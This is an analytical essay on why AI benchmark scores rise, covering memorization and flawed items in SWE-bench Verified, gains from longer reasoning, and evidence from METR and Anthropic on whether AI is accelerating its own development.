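SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code. It solves the problem if the edited program passes tests that the model cannot see. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures.

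OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16 per cent of the full 500. If all of them were impossible to solve, no model could legitimately score above about 84 per cent, so the slow rise in scores after 74.9 per cent might partly reflect this limit.

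GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, a problem in the Django software, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem's description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this setting in about version 4.1. A skilled programmer who had never seen the solution would have little reason to use that name, but a model trained on Django's release notes might well reproduce it. The 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the test, so memorization could raise scores by as much as they rose over the previous six months.

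OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models for signs that they had seen the problems before. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one original fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix when given only the problem's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from them.

We can measure that gain with fresh problems, written after the models finished training. If memory explains the whole difference between an older and a newer model, both models should do equally well on the fresh problems. A lower score for the newer model on the fresh problems than on the old ones isn't enough to show that memory explains the difference, because the fresh problems might be harder. They might also be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's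 tasks were broken too.

### Longer reasoning

A model's score can also rise because the model reasons for longer before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to separate this from other effects of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such training can improve a model's answers at a given length of reasoning, and it can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, which was about 30 times as long in his main example.

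He also compared how much computing power each kind of improvement takes. On a typical test, reasoning 100 times as long raises the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Developers need about 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to get the same rise from that training.

Suppose an old model scores 20 per cent using 10,000 tokens per problem, and a new one scores 75 per cent using 300,000. These figures are invented but close to the pattern Ord describes. If the new model scores 30 per cent when limited to 10,000 tokens, only 10 of the 55 points remain at a fixed budget. If longer reasoning explained the whole rise, the new model would score only 20 per cent at that limit. Some real gains do persist when the budget is fixed. By Ord's estimate, OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as the later GPT-5 to do equally well on SWE-bench and on a set of difficult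 science questions.

Longer reasoning isn't entirely separate from capability, though. The old model might have gained little from 300,000 tokens, because nobody had trained it to use them. In that case, the new model scored 75 per cent rather than 30 because it reasoned for longer, but the longer reasoning helped only because training had taught the model to use the extra tokens.

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when we hold something fixed:

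| If this explains the whole rise | Fresh problems | Same scoring rule | Same harness | Same token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | rise remains | rise remains | rise remains | rise remains |
| Problems seen in training | rise disappears | rise remains | rise remains | rise remains |
| A different scoring rule | rise remains | rise disappears | rise remains | rise remains |
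| A different harness | rise remains | rise remains | rise disappears | rise remains |
| Longer reasoning | rise remains | rise remains | rise remains | rise disappears |

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16 to 62.7 per cent remains when the harness is held fixed, but it might be smaller with a fixed token budget. Fixing the effort setting would not test this, since runs at the same setting can use very different numbers of tokens. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort scored 45 points more than its run at low effort but cost less (about $26,000, compared with about $38,000), so higher spending cannot explain the difference.

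### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Scores can also rise faster than they used to, and one explanation is that AI systems now help to build their successors. If each new model speeds up research, the next one arrives sooner or improves more, and then speeds up research further. This is called recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that he urged developers to slow the pace of improvement.

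A feedback loop of this kind would make the rate of progress rise. If progress instead comes from steady growth in inputs such as money and computing power, the rate should stay constant. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares several curves that represent these possibilities. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score and t is time. Adding a term ct² makes the rate b + 2ct, which keeps rising if c is positive. Another is a line with one break, where the rate changes and then stays constant.

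The answer also depends on how we measure progress. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows by more dollars each year, but always by 1 per cent, and nobody would call that an explosion. On a scale where equal steps stand for equal percentage gains, the account's growth is a straight line. A loop that compounds at a fixed rate could look just as steady on an index of AI capability.

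### The timing of the speed-up

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In 2024, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Popst, in a forum comment, says he thinks this happened at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. If he is right about the dates, feedback from those tools cannot explain the 2024 acceleration, because the help came after it began.

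Since September 2024 the index has risen about 14 points a year. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The rate for public models has therefore stayed roughly constant since the break in 2024.

Public scores leave out models that a company has built but not released. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, although the true figure could be anywhere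 from 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic had published lower estimates. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with it in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 does not by itself show acceleration, because the first number was only a lower limit and the estimates share much of their data.

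Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. But including them could also create a false speed-up, as a change of harness can. Suppose models are normally released three months after their training ends, and an analyst dated the older models by release but the newest by the end of training. The last year would then contain 15 months of progress and would seem 1.25 times as fast as earlier years. The delay would have to be almost 11 months to produce a speed-up of 1.9, so this difference in dating is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

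If Anthropic's models had improved at a constant rate, the speed-up would be 1, which is well outside METR's interval. But METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

### Whether AI caused it

Even if progress at Anthropic did double in speed, AI may not have been the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attribute the gains to Anthropic's spending on computing, which is growing even faster. METR's finding concerns only training, and companies also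 use a great deal of computing power to run experiments, so the sceptics may be partly right.

Popst suggests another cause. Developers have been scaling up methods that started from a very low level but will soon be very expensive. Ord makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which at first added only about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. The first tenfold increase therefore cost little, but each further one costs much more. This explanation predicts that fast progress will fade, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would keep making progress faster.

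The more direct evidence that AI helps researchers is hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. If the staff were right, something that AI does not speed up much must be holding back research at Anthropic, since overall progress only doubled. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could achieve. He started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

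Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate of AI's share, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but without the evidence nobody else can judge whether METR would have noticed if AI's share had been small. METR also thought that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

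### A weak loop

AI can speed up its own development without causing runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and notes that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

A simple model shows what a loop of that strength would do. Suppose each advance speeds up research enough to produce a further advance f times as large, after allowing for the fact that new ideas get harder to find. That advance produces another, and so on. The total is

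1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

as long as f is less than 1. At f = 1 each advance produces another of the same size, and the loop sustains itself. If that is the threshold Naam has in mind, his estimate puts f between 0.1 and 0.2. Progress would then settle at a constant rate, between 11 and 25 per cent faster than it would have been without the loop. On an index built from imperfect tests, such a small change would be hard to distinguish from steady growth in inputs.

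METR's later guesses imply a stronger loop. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI contributes 0.8 of the current 2, so f is about 0.4. This rough calculation assumes the loop has already had its full effect. It gives a loop two to four times as strong as Naam's, but less than half as strong as it must be to sustain itself. However, f may grow as AI takes over more of the research. At 0.6 the loop would multiply the rate of progress by 2.5, and at 0.8 by 5.

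### A loop hidden by slowdowns

A constant rate of progress doesn't prove that there is no feedback, because something else may be slowing progress at the same time. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 without AI's help, and AI added 5, the index would still gain 15 points a year. Feedback would then explain why progress didn't slow.

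This reply can make the hypothesis fit either result, because someone can count a rising rate as evidence of feedback and explain a constant rate by assuming a slowdown of just the right size. The slowdown needs its own evidence, such as the rising costs that Garicano and Imas measured, and an estimate of its size that does not come from the index.

The next year of Anthropic's scores should help distinguish some of the explanations. If the company's rate of progress has doubled, a strengthening loop predicts that the rate will keep rising, while Popst's explanation predicts that it will fall as the new methods become expensive. A weak loop and a single improvement unrelated to AI both predict that the rate will stay about the same, so the scores cannot distinguish between those two. Anthropic could test them by choosing at random which of its research projects may use its newest model, then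 comparing how quickly projects progress with and without it.
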